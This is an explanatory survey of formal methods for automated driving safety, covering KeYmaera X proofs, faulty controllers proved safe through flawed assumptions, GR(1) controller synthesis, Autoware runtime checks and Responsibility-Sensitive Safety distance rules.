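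An algorithm can in principle decide any such inequality, but the running time of practical versions grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. Users often have to simplify the inequalities by hand, or leave out facts the proof does not need, before the computer can finish.

The user's most important contribution is the invariant. No algorithm can prove every true statement about hybrid programs. KeYmaera X tries some candidate invariants automatically, but if they fail, the user has to supply one. Given the right invariant, KeYmaera X can prove small examples without further help.

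Every proof step passes through a small core program that accepts only a short list of axioms and rules. A mistake in the much larger proof-search code can waste time but cannot get a false step past the core. The final arithmetic may still depend on outside software, such as the commercial Wolfram Engine, which the user also has to trust.

Yuvaraj Selvaraj compared KeYmaera X with other verification tools at Chalmers University of Technology and Zenseact, a Swedish developer of driving software. Selvaraj (2022) reports in *Safety Proofs for Automated Driving using Formal Methods* that most of the effort with KeYmaera X went into repeated attempts to find the right assumptions and invariants. When a proof fails, the prover may give values of the variables that make the formula false. Tools that search a finite list of states also give the sequence of events that leads to the violation, which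 makes debugging easier, but they have to replace continuous motion with discrete steps.

### Larger proofs

A moving car ahead makes the braking problem harder because it may brake at any moment. In *Adaptive Cruise Control* (2011), Loos, Platzer and Nistor verified a system in which each car controls its distance to the next. In the single-lane part of their model, as described in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013), the leading car may choose any acceleration within its range, and the following car has to keep a safe distance whatever the leader chooses.

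The full proof covers a highway with any number of cars. Only a proof can do this, because testers could never try every number. In *SPLAT! How to Avoid Bugs while Driving on the Highway*, Loos called it the first machine-checked verification of adaptive cruise control for such a system.

Researchers have also used KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, on systems other than cars. *Formal Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Theorem Proving* (2020) lists proofs about the European Train Control System, ground robots, aircraft roundabout manoeuvres and an airborne collision avoidance system.

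Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022), in *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, applied the method to a feature that drives a car within its lane at up to 100 km/h without supervision. In their design, a nominal controller handles ordinary driving and requests an acceleration, and a safety controller overrides the request if it is unsafe. The model lets the nominal controller request any acceleration within its limits. The proof therefore holds for any nominal controller that respects those limits, even a neural network, and developers can replace it without redoing the proof.

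The researchers proved five variants of the safety controller correct. Each variant must keep the car from exceeding a given speed at or beyond a given position, both supplied by another component. The researchers assumed, but did not prove, that a car within these limits avoids a collision. If the other component puts the critical position behind the obstacle instead of in front of it, the car crashes even though the theorem still holds.

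### A valid proof of a faulty controller

An environment assumption should exclude situations that no controller could handle, but it can also exclude situations that the controller itself caused. In *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic*, Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2022) proved a faulty controller safe in KeYmaera X, using an example based on an automated driving feature.

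In their model, perception reports the obstacle's position afresh in every cycle. The position may take any value, as long as the gap is at least the car's braking distance, v²/(2b). This looks like a fair assumption, since a closer obstacle is unavoidable. The controller lets the car accelerate if

gap ≥ vT + aT²/2

This is the test from the braking example without its last term. The controller checks that the car will not reach the obstacle during the coming cycle, but not that the car can still stop afterwards. With the figures above, it would let a car at 20 m/s accelerate when the obstacle is just over two metres away.

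Selvaraj and colleagues trace one cycle through the model. The car stands still, one metre from an obstacle. The cycle lasts one second, the maximum acceleration is 2 m/s², and the assumed braking rate is 3 m/s². The faulty test requires a gap of one metre, so the test passes. The car accelerates at 1.8 m/s², and by the end of the cycle it has covered 0.9 metres and is moving at 1.8 m/s. It needs about 0.54 metres to stop but has only 0.1 metres left.

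On a real road the obstacle would stay where it is, and the car would hit it. In the model, an obstacle that stays put would now break the assumption about the gap, so the logic discards that run. In every remaining run, the obstacle has moved at least 0.44 metres further away and the car never passes it, so KeYmaera X accepts the proof with the invariant x ≤ m.

The proof is correct. The assumption was meant to limit what the surroundings may do to the car, but because it depends on the car's speed, the controller can break it by driving too fast. The earlier braking example avoids this problem because the position m is constant. However, a real car keeps detecting new obstacles, so the position cannot always be fixed.

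In the researchers' second example, the assumptions make the safety controller unnecessary. The model has the same faulty test, but it also assumes that the nominal controller never requests an acceleration that would take the car further than its braking distance in one cycle. The gap is always at least the braking distance, so the car cannot reach the obstacle within a cycle whatever the safety controller does. The proof would still succeed if engineers deleted the safety controller from the model, so it is no evidence that the safety controller works.

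### Two conditions that expose these errors

Selvaraj and colleagues add one condition for each error, and they proved in KeYmaera X that the conditions do their job.

The first condition requires that the surroundings be free to behave normally in every state that satisfies the invariant. For the stationary obstacle, the model must always allow the obstacle to stay where it is. The invariant x ≤ m fails this condition because it holds when the car is 0.1 metres from the obstacle at 1.8 m/s, and in that state the model forces the obstacle to move.

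The engineer then has to find a stronger invariant. A good candidate is the environment assumption that the gap is at least v²/(2b). This invariant satisfies the new condition but fails the second obligation of the loop invariant, because the faulty controller can start a cycle with a large enough gap and end it with one that is too small. With the new condition added, no proof exists for the faulty controller.

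The second condition checks that the safety controller is needed. Without it, the rest of the system must be able to break the invariant from at least one state that satisfies the invariant. The example with the overly strong assumption fails this condition because the car stays behind the obstacle even without the controller.

The researchers then restored the missing braking term, which gives the same accelerating condition as in the worked proof. The corrected controller passes all the checks with the stronger invariant. With the weak invariant x ≤ m, the ordinary proof succeeds but the added conditions fail, even though the controller is correct. A failed check therefore shows only that the proof is not yet good evidence for the controller, which may still be correct.

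The engineer still has to decide what counts as normal behaviour. In this example, normal behaviour includes an obstacle staying put or moving away, but not rolling towards the car. The environment assumption still excludes an obstacle that rolls to within the braking distance, so the corrected proof gives no guarantee in that case. The two conditions also address only two kinds of modelling error, and Selvaraj's thesis leaves open which others could undermine a proof.

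These checks take little effort compared with the harm that trusting a bad proof could do, so it would make sense for assessors to ask for them whenever a safety case relies on such a theorem. Monitoring the assumptions while the car drives would not be enough here, because by the time the monitor detected the short gap, the car could no longer stop in time.

### From a proof to Autoware

All these proofs concern designs. The software in a car is much longer than its design, and its programmers may have departed from it. Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, measured how often one real driving program behaved as a proved model requires. The program is part of Autoware, an open-source driving system used in research and in real vehicles, and computes the steering and acceleration to follow a planned path.

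A detailed model of this component contains trigonometric functions, which make proofs in KeYmaera X difficult. Ishii therefore adapted a simpler model that Bohrer and colleagues published for ground robots in 2019. It describes the next target point on the path relative to the car. In each cycle, the controller may choose any curvature and acceleration for which the target lies close to the arc the car is travelling on, and the car either already has the right speed or has enough distance left to reach that speed.

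Ishii proved that, in the simple model, the car always stays close to an arc that leads to the target, and that if it reaches the target, its speed is within the allowed range. Ishii also proved that as long as the car is moving and the target lies ahead, some sequence of control choices will take it there at an allowed speed.

Bohrer and colleagues had proved both properties for their version, but their proofs relied on commands that recent releases of KeYmaera X no longer include. Ishii had to redo the proofs from scratch, following the same overall structure. The old theorems were still true, but an assessor could not have rerun their proofs in the current prover. Proofs therefore need maintenance even when the vehicle and the specification stay the same.

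To connect the proofs to the software, Ishii showed that the detailed model can do only what the simple model can, as long as the detailed model's starting state and control choices meet the simple model's conditions. KeYmaera X can generate programs that check such conditions, as *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes, but Ishii wrote the checks by hand and ran them on recorded data to see how often Autoware meets the conditions.

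The recordings came from 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo. Ishii ran each task in a lightweight simulator and in AWSIM, which has a more detailed physics engine. Seven tasks in the first and 19 in the second produced no data because planning or control failed. Ishii cut the remaining recordings into overlapping windows, each of which follows the car from one position to its target point. There were more than 2,600 windows from the lightweight simulator and about 2,000 from AWSIM. With a tolerance of 0.2 metres in position and 0.8 m/s in speed, the results were:

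| Outcome | Lightweight simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state outside the proof's conditions | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| Conditions met, target reached | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Conditions met, target missed | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Conditions broken, target reached | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Conditions broken, target missed | 5.7% | 10.3% |

No window that met the conditions missed its target at any tolerance Ishii tried. This is stronger than what the theorem guarantees, which is that some sequence of control choices reaches the target, not that Autoware will choose it. The absence of misses is therefore a test result, with the usual limits of testing. Ishii also had to exclude windows whose data did not cover the whole approach to the target.

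The proof did not apply in the other 16% of windows in the lightweight simulator and 23% in AWSIM. Tightening the tolerance to 0.05 metres reduced the share of windows that met the conditions and reached the target to 63.9% in the lightweight simulator and 43.7% in AWSIM. Loosening it to 0.8 metres raised the share only slightly, to 84.9% and 80.7%. Windows met the conditions less often in AWSIM, the more realistic simulator, which suggests that a real car would meet them even less often.

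Ishii's properties concern following a path, and the study leaves collision avoidance for future work. A car could therefore satisfy every property while following a path into a parked lorry.

The recordings also show that Autoware's controller did not always keep to its configured limit of 1 m/s² on acceleration and braking. Ishii raised the limit in the model to 1.5 m/s² to accommodate most of the commands that exceeded 1 m/s², but a few still reached about 2.5 m/s². In the braking example, a car that accelerates at 2.5 m/s² instead of 1 m/s² needs about half a metre more to stop in time, and a proof that relied on the configured limit would not have included that extra distance.

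## Computing a navigation controller from a specification

In the braking proof, an engineer wrote the controller and then had to find an invariant for it, whereas synthesis computes both. *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning* (Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) describes a method that computes a controller from a model of the robot, a class of admissible environments and a task. The controller achieves the task in every environment in that class.

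### Dividing the map into regions

A car's position and speed can take infinitely many values, but the algorithms described here search a finite list of states. Engineers therefore divide the map into cells, drawing the boundaries so that each statement in the specification, such as "the car is in the junction", is either true or false throughout a cell. Then they work out which cells the car can move between. Wongpiromsarn, Karaman and Frazzoli, in *Synthesis of Provably Correct Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles in Urban Environments*, count a move between two cells as possible only if some low-level controller can take the car from one to the other without leaving those cells. The synthesized controller picks the next cell and the low-level controller steers the car there. A plan that is correct for the cells is then also correct for the car's continuous motion, as far as the model describes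 that motion.

The example uses a greatly simplified model in which the car's velocity equals the commanded velocity plus a disturbance of up to a tenth of the maximum command. The modeled car can stop almost instantly, so the model doesn't account for braking distance.

DeCastro, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamics-Based Reactive Synthesis and Automated Revisions for High-Level Robot Control*, show that inertia can make a task impossible even if it has a solution on a map that ignores inertia. For example, a robot has to visit two rooms with a door between them and avoid the door when it is closed, on the assumption that the door opens again and again. Because of its inertia, the robot may be unable to stop when the door closes. The researchers therefore divide the robot's possible states into a fine grid and list, for each command, every cell in which the robot might end up. If no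 controller exists for that grid, their software suggests extra assumptions, such as that the door must not close while the robot is within a metre of it.

### Writing the task in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic adds a few operators about time to ordinary logic. It describes a drive as an endless sequence of steps.

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G p | p is true at every step |
| F p | p is true now or at some later step |
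| X p | p is true at the next step |
| p U q | p stays true until q becomes true, and q does become true |
| G F p | p is true again and again, without end |

The engineers also write the map as a formula. If a car in region A can only stay there or move into junction J, they write G (car in A → X (car in A or car in J)).

Translating a rule into this notation often exposes an ambiguity. The DARPA Urban Challenge rules required vehicles to pass checkpoints in the correct sequence. Wongpiromsarn, Karaman and Frazzoli point out that this could forbid a vehicle from driving through the second checkpoint before the first. It could also allow the vehicle to do so but require it to return to the second checkpoint after passing the first for the pass to count, which was what the organisers intended.

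Most of the work on vehicles uses a restricted form of the logic called GR(1), short for Generalized Reactivity(1). A GR(1) formula has environment assumptions on the left and requirements on the right:

(start ∧ G safe ∧ G F live)ₑₙᵥ → (start ∧ G safe ∧ G F live)꜀ₐᵣ

Each side has the same three parts. "Start" describes the first step, "safe" limits what may happen from one step to the next, and "live" lists things that must happen again and again.

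### A junction as a game

Suppose a car starts in region A, must cross junction J and has to reach region B on the far side. At each step it can stay where it is or move one region forward. A pedestrian either is in the junction or is not. The car must satisfy

G ¬(car in J ∧ pedestrian in J) ∧ G F (car in B)

A car that reaches B and parks there satisfies the second part.

The car cannot control the pedestrian, so the algorithm treats the drive as a game against an opponent who decides where the pedestrian is. In each round, the opponent chooses whether a pedestrian is in the junction, and the car sees this choice before it moves. A state is winning if the car can meet the requirement from that state whatever the opponent chooses in each round.

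The game has six states: three positions for the car, each with or without a pedestrian. The specification forbids one of them. The algorithm finds the winning states by working backwards from the goal:

1. B is winning, because the car can stay there whatever the pedestrian does.
2. J without a pedestrian is winning, because the car can drive on to B even if a pedestrian now steps in.
3. From A, the car has to enter J, which it may do only when the junction is clear. The opponent can keep a pedestrian there in every round, so no move is certain to bring the car closer to B. The algorithm finds no further winning states and stops.

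The car starts in A, which is not a winning state, so no controller can guarantee the task. The opponent can defeat any controller with a pedestrian who never leaves.

Now add the assumption G F (no pedestrian in J), which means that pedestrians always clear the junction eventually. The algorithm can then also accept a state in which the car waits, provided that waiting forever would contradict the assumption. In each round at A, either the junction is clear and the car enters, or a pedestrian is there and the car stays. It can be stuck at A forever only if a pedestrian is in the junction in every round, which the assumption rules out. A is therefore a winning state, and the engineers can read off the controller from the moves that justified each step:

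| Car's position | Pedestrian in the junction? | Move |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Wait |
| A | No | Enter J |
| J | Yes or no | Drive on to B |
| B | Yes or no | Stay |

The set of winning states serves the same purpose as the loop invariant in the previous section, because the car starts in the set and every move in the table keeps it there. The algorithm finds this set without human help, but it can handle only finitely many states.

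The controller does not limit how long the car waits. If the junction stays busy for an hour, the car waits for an hour, and both the assumption and the guarantee still hold.

The order of moves also contains an assumption, namely that the car reacts instantly. If the car had to commit itself before seeing the pedestrian, the opponent could put a pedestrian in the junction just as the car entered, and knowing that the junction will clear later would not help. A longer junction causes a similar problem. If crossing takes two steps, a pedestrian can step out while the car is halfway across. The engineers would then need a safety assumption as well:

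G (car in J → X no pedestrian in J)

Under this assumption, nobody steps out in front of a car that is already in the junction. An interlock can enforce the similar assumption about the door, but no such device controls pedestrians.

### Finding the missing assumptions

When no controller exists, a common reason is that the specification assumes too little about the environment, according to *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008). The paper gives an algorithm that computes the missing assumptions. The algorithm first deletes as few of the environment's moves as possible, which gives a safety assumption. It then requires the environment to choose certain remaining moves fairly, which gives a liveness assumption. Finding the smallest set of moves that need this fairness requirement is computationally hard, so the algorithm looks for a set from which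 no single move can be dropped.

They look for weak assumptions because strong ones make the task too easy. Assuming that no pedestrian ever enters the junction would produce a controller, but a useless one. Even the weakest assumption that makes a controller possible may not hold in reality, so somebody still has to check whether pedestrians behave that way. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) warns that engineers may choose assumptions mainly because they make a controller possible, rather than for how well they describe the real surroundings.

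### The cost of the computation

For full linear temporal logic, the worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the formula's length n. It grows like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, which is about four billion for n = 5 and 18 billion billion for n = 6. Restricting formulas to GR(1) makes the running time polynomial in the number of states, which is why Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas (2007) adopted it for robots in *Where's Waldo?*. GR(1) excludes some formulas, such as a direct requirement that something eventually becomes true and stays true.

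The standard GR(1) algorithm has three nested loops. The innermost loop finds states where the car can wait for as long as an assumption, such as A in the example, remains unfulfilled. The middle loop works backwards from a goal. The outermost loop discards states from which the car could reach one goal but not continue to the next. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives the running time as quadratic in the number of states and transitions.

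Quadratic growth in running time is manageable only when there are few states, and N variables with M possible values each give up to Mᴺ states. Each extra yes-or-no fact, such as whether a cell contains an obstacle, doubles the number of states and can quadruple the running time, so ten more can multiply it by about a million. GR(1) is therefore practical for long lists of rules, but not for detailed maps with many road users.

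Bozga and Sifakis (2022), in *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems*, consider synthesis too computationally demanding for many uses and rely on contracts between components instead. In their design, a central coordinator assigns each vehicle a free stretch of road, and each vehicle must be able to stop within its stretch. If the stretches do not overlap at the start of a cycle, the coordinator can assign new ones that do not overlap either, so non-overlap is the loop invariant for the whole traffic system. The proof holds however each vehicle controls its speed, as long as the vehicle keeps its contract. But the coordinator must have every vehicle's position, and every vehicle must follow its instructions, which rules out ordinary mixed traffic.

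### Controllers for the Urban Challenge

The 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge gave researchers a realistic set of traffic rules. In *Automatically synthesizing a planning and control subsystem for the DARPA urban challenge*, Kress-Gazit and Pappas (2008) computed a controller that follows those rules as long as its sensor data is correct. Engineers write the rules in structured English, which software translates into temporal logic. They can change a rule by editing a sentence and running the synthesis again.

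A single formula for the whole mission would have produced too many states. *Correct, Reactive, High-Level Robot Control* (2011) uses the same mission to illustrate two ways to avoid this problem, one of which is to split the specification. For the Urban Challenge, the researchers divided it into four sets of requirements and computed four state machines that run together. The state machine for behaviour on the road could be reused until the traffic laws changed, but the one that drives the route had to be computed for each new map and list of checkpoints. In simulation, the car waited at a blocked road before taking another route, and it let another car go first at a four-way stop. The simulated car moved along a line, and the researchers assumed that its low-level controllers worked, so the simulation did not test steering or braking.

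*Receding Horizon Temporal Logic Planning* (Wongpiromsarn, Topcu and Murray, 2012) reduces the computation by shortening the planning horizon. Engineers group the states by how close they are to the destination, and the algorithm computes a controller that only has to take the car a few groups closer. Once the car has made some progress, the algorithm computes the next controller. If each of 40 cells may or may not contain an obstacle, there are about a trillion possible combinations, compared with 64 for a window of six cells.

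Short plans can lead into dead ends, so the method requires every short plan to preserve a condition that guarantees the next short problem has a solution. The horizon also has to be long enough. If it covered only the next cell, the car might not be able to plan a way around a parked vehicle and back into its lane.

Wongpiromsarn, Karaman and Frazzoli applied this method to the on-road driving rules of the Urban Challenge. Their formulas cover minimum distance from obstacles, speed limits, passing, stop lines, precedence at junctions, merging and left turns. The example map has ten stretches of road, each two cells wide, and four junctions. A horizon of two cells was long enough. The resulting controllers are state machines with between 571 and 2,434 states, and each took between 0.7 and 6.5 seconds to compute on a 2.8 GHz laptop. A car at 50 km/h covers about 90 metres in 6.5 seconds, so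 the slowest controller would have had to be computed well before the car needed it. A current computer would be faster, but a busier map would have more states.

To obtain any controller at all, the researchers had to add 11 assumptions. Some of them are modest, for example that the car does not start in a collision. Others exclude much of what makes driving dangerous:

- The road is not blocked.
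- The car always detects obstacles and other vehicles before it gets within one cell of them.
- Other vehicles keep to the rule about staying in lane.
- No vehicle hits the car from behind while it is moving forward, or from any direction when it stops.
- Again and again, there is a moment with no oncoming traffic in the left lane, and a moment with no vehicle that has right of way at the junction.

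One of the formulas also assumes that other vehicles obey the speed limit. Before merging, the car checks a stretch of road whose length is the required time gap multiplied by the speed limit. With a gap of five seconds and a limit of 50 km/h, that is 69 metres. A vehicle doing 80 km/h just beyond that stretch arrives in about three seconds instead of five. The researchers note that the engineers could replace the speed limit in the formula with the vehicles' real maximum speed. The car would then check a longer stretch, and on a busy road it would wait longer for a gap.

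### When an assumption fails on the road

The consequences depend on which part of the formula contains the failed assumption. If a street festival fills the junction all day, it breaks the liveness assumption that the junction repeatedly clears, but the table still contains the right move, which is to wait. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers et al., 2014) explains that GR(1) synthesis requires the car to keep its own safety rules for at least as long as its surroundings keep theirs. The car therefore loses only its guarantee of progress.

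Like a progress violation, a broken liveness assumption has no definite moment at which the car could detect it. An engineer could add a timeout of, say, two minutes, but that number would not come from the proof. In *Courteous Cars*, Kress-Gazit, Conner and colleagues (2008) found that a hazard signal at the wrong moment could deadlock cars running their synthesized controllers, and remarked that even people find it hard to decide when and how long to stop.

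A broken safety assumption is worse. If a pedestrian steps out while the car is halfway across the two-step junction, the table may have no row for that situation, because the algorithm only had to compute moves for situations that the assumptions allow. The car's next move then depends on how the programmers handled missing entries, and the proof does not cover it. *INPROVF* (2025) treats such violations as something to expect when a robot carries out its task, and proposes a way to repair the controller afterwards.

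If the table does have a row for the situation, its contents may be arbitrary, because any behaviour satisfies the formula once an assumption is false. Bloem and colleagues give the example of a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 planes arriving at the same time. If 100 arrive, the system could stop serving all of them and still be formally correct. A synthesis tool can use this freedom to make the controller smaller. Some methods compute controllers that tolerate a limited number of violated assumptions, provided that the assumptions then hold long enough for the system to recover.

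The controller itself can also break an assumption. Majumdar and colleagues demonstrate this with two robots in a maze of two rows and three columns, where robots can change rows only in the middle column. The first robot has to keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners, but the second might park in the middle and block the way. The researchers therefore assume that the second robot keeps visiting the other two corners, so that it always eventually leaves the middle.

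For this problem, the synthesis tool slugs returned a controller in which the first robot waits until the second has moved to the upper row, then drives to the lower left corner and stays there forever. The second robot can then never return to that corner, which makes the assumption false and therefore the formula true. The first robot never reaches the upper left corner, although reaching it was half the task. Similarly, a controller for a narrow road that assumes oncoming drivers eventually get through could satisfy its specification by blocking them.

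The faulty braking controller in the previous section passed its proof for the same reason. Its own speed broke the assumption about the obstacle. An engineer had made a mistake in that controller, whereas the engineers in the maze example had only written a reasonable-looking formula, and the algorithm returned one of the many controllers that satisfy it.

To fix this, Majumdar and colleagues require that the surroundings can still fulfil their liveness assumptions at every point. Engineers cannot express this requirement in linear temporal logic, because it concerns which futures remain possible and the logic describes only one sequence of events at a time. Yin and colleagues give a similar example of a robot that must always have an escape route but need not use it. Majumdar and colleagues' algorithm adds a fourth nested loop, but its worst-case complexity remains quadratic. With this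 algorithm, the two robots in the maze take turns in the middle, as intended.

Bloem and colleagues also discuss a stricter check, which engineers can run before synthesis by swapping the roles in the game. The check tests whether the surroundings could fulfil the assumptions whatever the car did. If they could, no controller can win by preventing them from doing so. Many reasonable assumptions about traffic would fail this check, because a car can block almost any other road user.

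## Checking each manoeuvre against what other traffic may lawfully do

Synthesis has to find a move for every situation in the model before the car sets off, so the computation grows quickly with each extra road user. A driving system that checks only its current situation has far less to compute. It only has to show that its next manoeuvre is safe given the positions and speeds of nearby road users, which it gets from its sensors.

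Almost any manoeuvre could become unsafe if other drivers did the worst thing physically possible, so the check has to assume that they stay within certain limits. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) takes these limits from the idea of reasonable care and turns them into conditions, such as minimum distances, which people prove in advance for each kind of situation. Online verification takes its limits largely from traffic law and repeatedly computes, during the drive, every place that other road users could lawfully reach.

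### A following distance that counts on the lead car's braking

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, introduced RSS at Mobileye, a supplier of driving systems. They point out that a car surrounded by other vehicles on a busy highway cannot escape if those vehicles close in, and that it could avoid such positions only by staying parked. They therefore require that the car never cause an accident, though it may still be involved in one.

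Their standard is the duty of care in tort law, which obliges people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. They express it as five rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not take right of way that others have not given, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

The first rule becomes a minimum following distance. In the worst case, the lead car brakes as hard as it can while the car behind is still accelerating. Let v be the speed of the rear car and w the speed of the lead car. During its response time ρ, the rear car accelerates at no more than a, and then it brakes at b or harder. The lead car brakes at no more than B. Before it stops, the rear car covers at most

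vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b)

and the lead car covers at least w²/(2B). The gap has to make up the difference:

gap > vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

If the right-hand side is negative, any gap above zero is enough. The first three terms are the braking proof's test for accelerating, with the response time in place of the control cycle. The last term subtracts the lead car's stopping distance from the gap the rear car must keep.

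The formula compares only the two stopping points, which is enough as long as B is greater than b. Once the two cars have the same speed, the lead car slows down faster, so the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest at the start or at the end.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The lead car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car covers 10.25 metres while it responds and 55.1 metres while it brakes from 21 m/s, and the lead car covers 25 metres while it brakes. The minimum gap is therefore 40.4 metres, or about two seconds of driving.

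A car may drive as it likes while the gap to the car ahead is large enough. When the gap becomes too small, the car must start braking at b or harder within the response time and keep braking until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car with this "proper response" never hits the car ahead, as long as that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. Their proof is on paper, but *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a machine-checked version in KeYmaera X and a translation into Python code that preserves the safety proof.

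The rule also scales well with traffic. The car calculates the highest acceleration it may use for each neighbour separately, then takes the lowest of these values. This works only because the rules never require opposite actions. If a car also had to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind, it could have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

### One rule for each manoeuvre

The minimum following distance applies to two cars travelling in the same direction in one lane, and is calculated by subtracting the front car's stopping distance from the rear car's. If the cars are driving towards each other, the two stopping distances are added instead. With the figures above and an oncoming car that brakes at 6 m/s², the minimum gap is 112 metres instead of 40.

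Applying a rule outside its scenario can be dangerous. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (Haydon, Bondu and colleagues, 2023) cites a test in which the autopilot of the CARLA driving simulator behaved dangerously at an intersection even though an RSS software library was supervising it. According to the paper, the library essentially used the following-distance rule, which does not address crossing traffic.

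To guarantee a whole drive, engineers need a list of rules with no gaps. At every moment, either the condition of some rule must hold or the car must be carrying out a proper response that it began in time. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, considers producing such a list an enormous effort, because there are so many scenarios and even the simple rule for following another car takes about a page to prove.

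Some manoeuvres also have a goal that collision avoidance alone won't achieve. Consider a car that must cross two lanes to stop at a given point on the hard shoulder, with three other vehicles around it. A car that only keeps its distance may never find a gap and drive past the stopping point. Hasuo, Eberhart and colleagues (2022), in *Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic*, extended RSS to cover such goals. Their proofs establish statements of the form

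{A} α {B} : S

which means that if A is true at the start, the manoeuvre α ends with B true and keeps S true throughout. For the emergency stop, B is "standing at the chosen point on the shoulder" and S is "at a safe distance from every other vehicle".

The engineers choose B and S and then work backwards to find α and A. Hasuo (2023), in *Proving Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles*, shows the steps:

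1. Split the manoeuvre into stages: prepare in the first lane, change to the second, change to the shoulder, stop. Make one branch for merging ahead of a certain vehicle and another for merging behind it.
2. Choose a control strategy for each stage, such as "accelerate, then cruise".
3. Start with the last stage and calculate what has to be true when it begins. Braking to a given point, for example, limits how fast the car may be going when it enters the shoulder. This condition becomes part of the goal of the stage before.
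4. Collect the conditions that reach the start. The car can guarantee the stop if at least one of them is true, and the true one determines which sequence of strategies to use.

In one of Hasuo's simulations, a car with the original rule avoided collisions but never reached the shoulder, while a car with the goal-aware rule braked, merged behind the other vehicle and stopped where it should. In another, the goal-aware car accelerated and merged in front, arriving sooner than a car with the original rule. It could drive more assertively because the whole sequence of manoeuvres had been proved to work.

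The National Institute of Informatics' *A New Method for Mathematically Proving the Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles* (2022) puts the time needed for a complex scenario at "only a few weeks". A year later, Hasuo estimated about one person-month per scenario and added that different traffic laws and customs need different rules. At that rate, 100 scenarios under ten sets of laws would take about 80 person-years if no rules could be shared. A large manufacturer could pay for that but would still need to know which 100 scenarios to choose.

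Software can shorten the work. Haydon and colleagues modelled a car turning right across oncoming traffic, as drivers do in Japan, and had a program calculate the condition under which braking to a stop would be safe. The calculation took a couple of minutes, with some simple facts supplied by hand. They then ran 23,328 simulations, eight for each of 2,916 combinations of starting positions and speeds. No car crashed in the 2,296 cases that met the condition. 558 of the other 620 led to a crash in at least one simulation, so the condition was rarely too cautious.

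However, those simulations could not test the model's main assumption, that the oncoming driver brakes on seeing the car in the junction, because it is also built into the simulator. Neither includes a driver who misses the car while looking at a phone.

The emergency stop depends on an even stronger assumption, that the other vehicles keep a constant speed. In *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023) therefore proved a weaker guarantee for traffic that changes speed. As soon as another vehicle accelerates or brakes, the car switches to the original distance rule. It is then not guaranteed to reach the shoulder, but it still avoids collisions, provided nobody hits it from behind. In one simulation, a vehicle ahead braked for two seconds while the car was speeding up to merge. The car gave up the attempt and braked, then later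 merged behind the other vehicle and reached its stopping point.

Hasuo argues that RSS rules are a lasting investment because a proved theorem never becomes false. The proof does remain valid when a road loses its hard shoulder, but a rule for the hard shoulder is then of little use on that road.

### Ice, hills and unknown brakes

The distance formula needs four numbers besides the speeds, and a car cannot measure any of them precisely. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines what happens to the guarantee when these numbers vary. Intel, Mobileye's parent company, funded the work and employed one of the three researchers, so the criticism comes from people who wanted RSS to succeed.

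Braking depends on the grip between tyres and road. On a downhill slope, gravity works against the brakes. If the friction coefficient is 0.1, which is typical of ice, a car on a 10% downhill slope cannot slow down. Bends reduce braking too, because the tyres use some of the same grip to supply the sideways force. If a car's tyres can produce 8 m/s² in total and it needs 6 m/s² to stay in the bend, it has about 5.3 m/s² left for braking.

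The lead car's brakes are harder still to assess, since better tyres or a brake upgrade may let it stop faster than the standard model. If the lead car in the earlier example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, its stopping distance is five metres shorter, and in the worst case the car behind hits it at about 23 km/h, even though that car kept the distance proved safe. A lead car that hits a fallen boulder stops faster than any brakes could stop it.

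Koopman and colleagues calculated the minimum following distance for two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) under different braking limits. The distance is about 40 metres on a good surface, where the rear car brakes at 0.6 g or more and the lead car at no more than 1 g. It rises to 727 metres if the rear car may brake at as little as 0.05 g, as on ice, and the lead car's braking has no upper limit. A car that always kept 727 metres back would be safe, but nobody would want to use it, and other drivers would constantly fill the gap.

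Koopman and colleagues also found a case that the original formula does not cover. It arises when the rear car can brake harder than the vehicle ahead, for example at 8 m/s² behind a lorry that can brake at no more than 4. At 20 m/s, with the other figures unchanged, the formula gives a minimum gap of zero, because the car would stop well behind the lorry. But the car closes in by 0.75 metres during its response time and by another 1.1 metres before its speed drops to the lorry's, so it needs a gap of about 1.9 metres to avoid touching the lorry while both are braking. The original proof excluded this case by assuming that the lead car can brake harder. Koopman and colleagues added a second formula for it.

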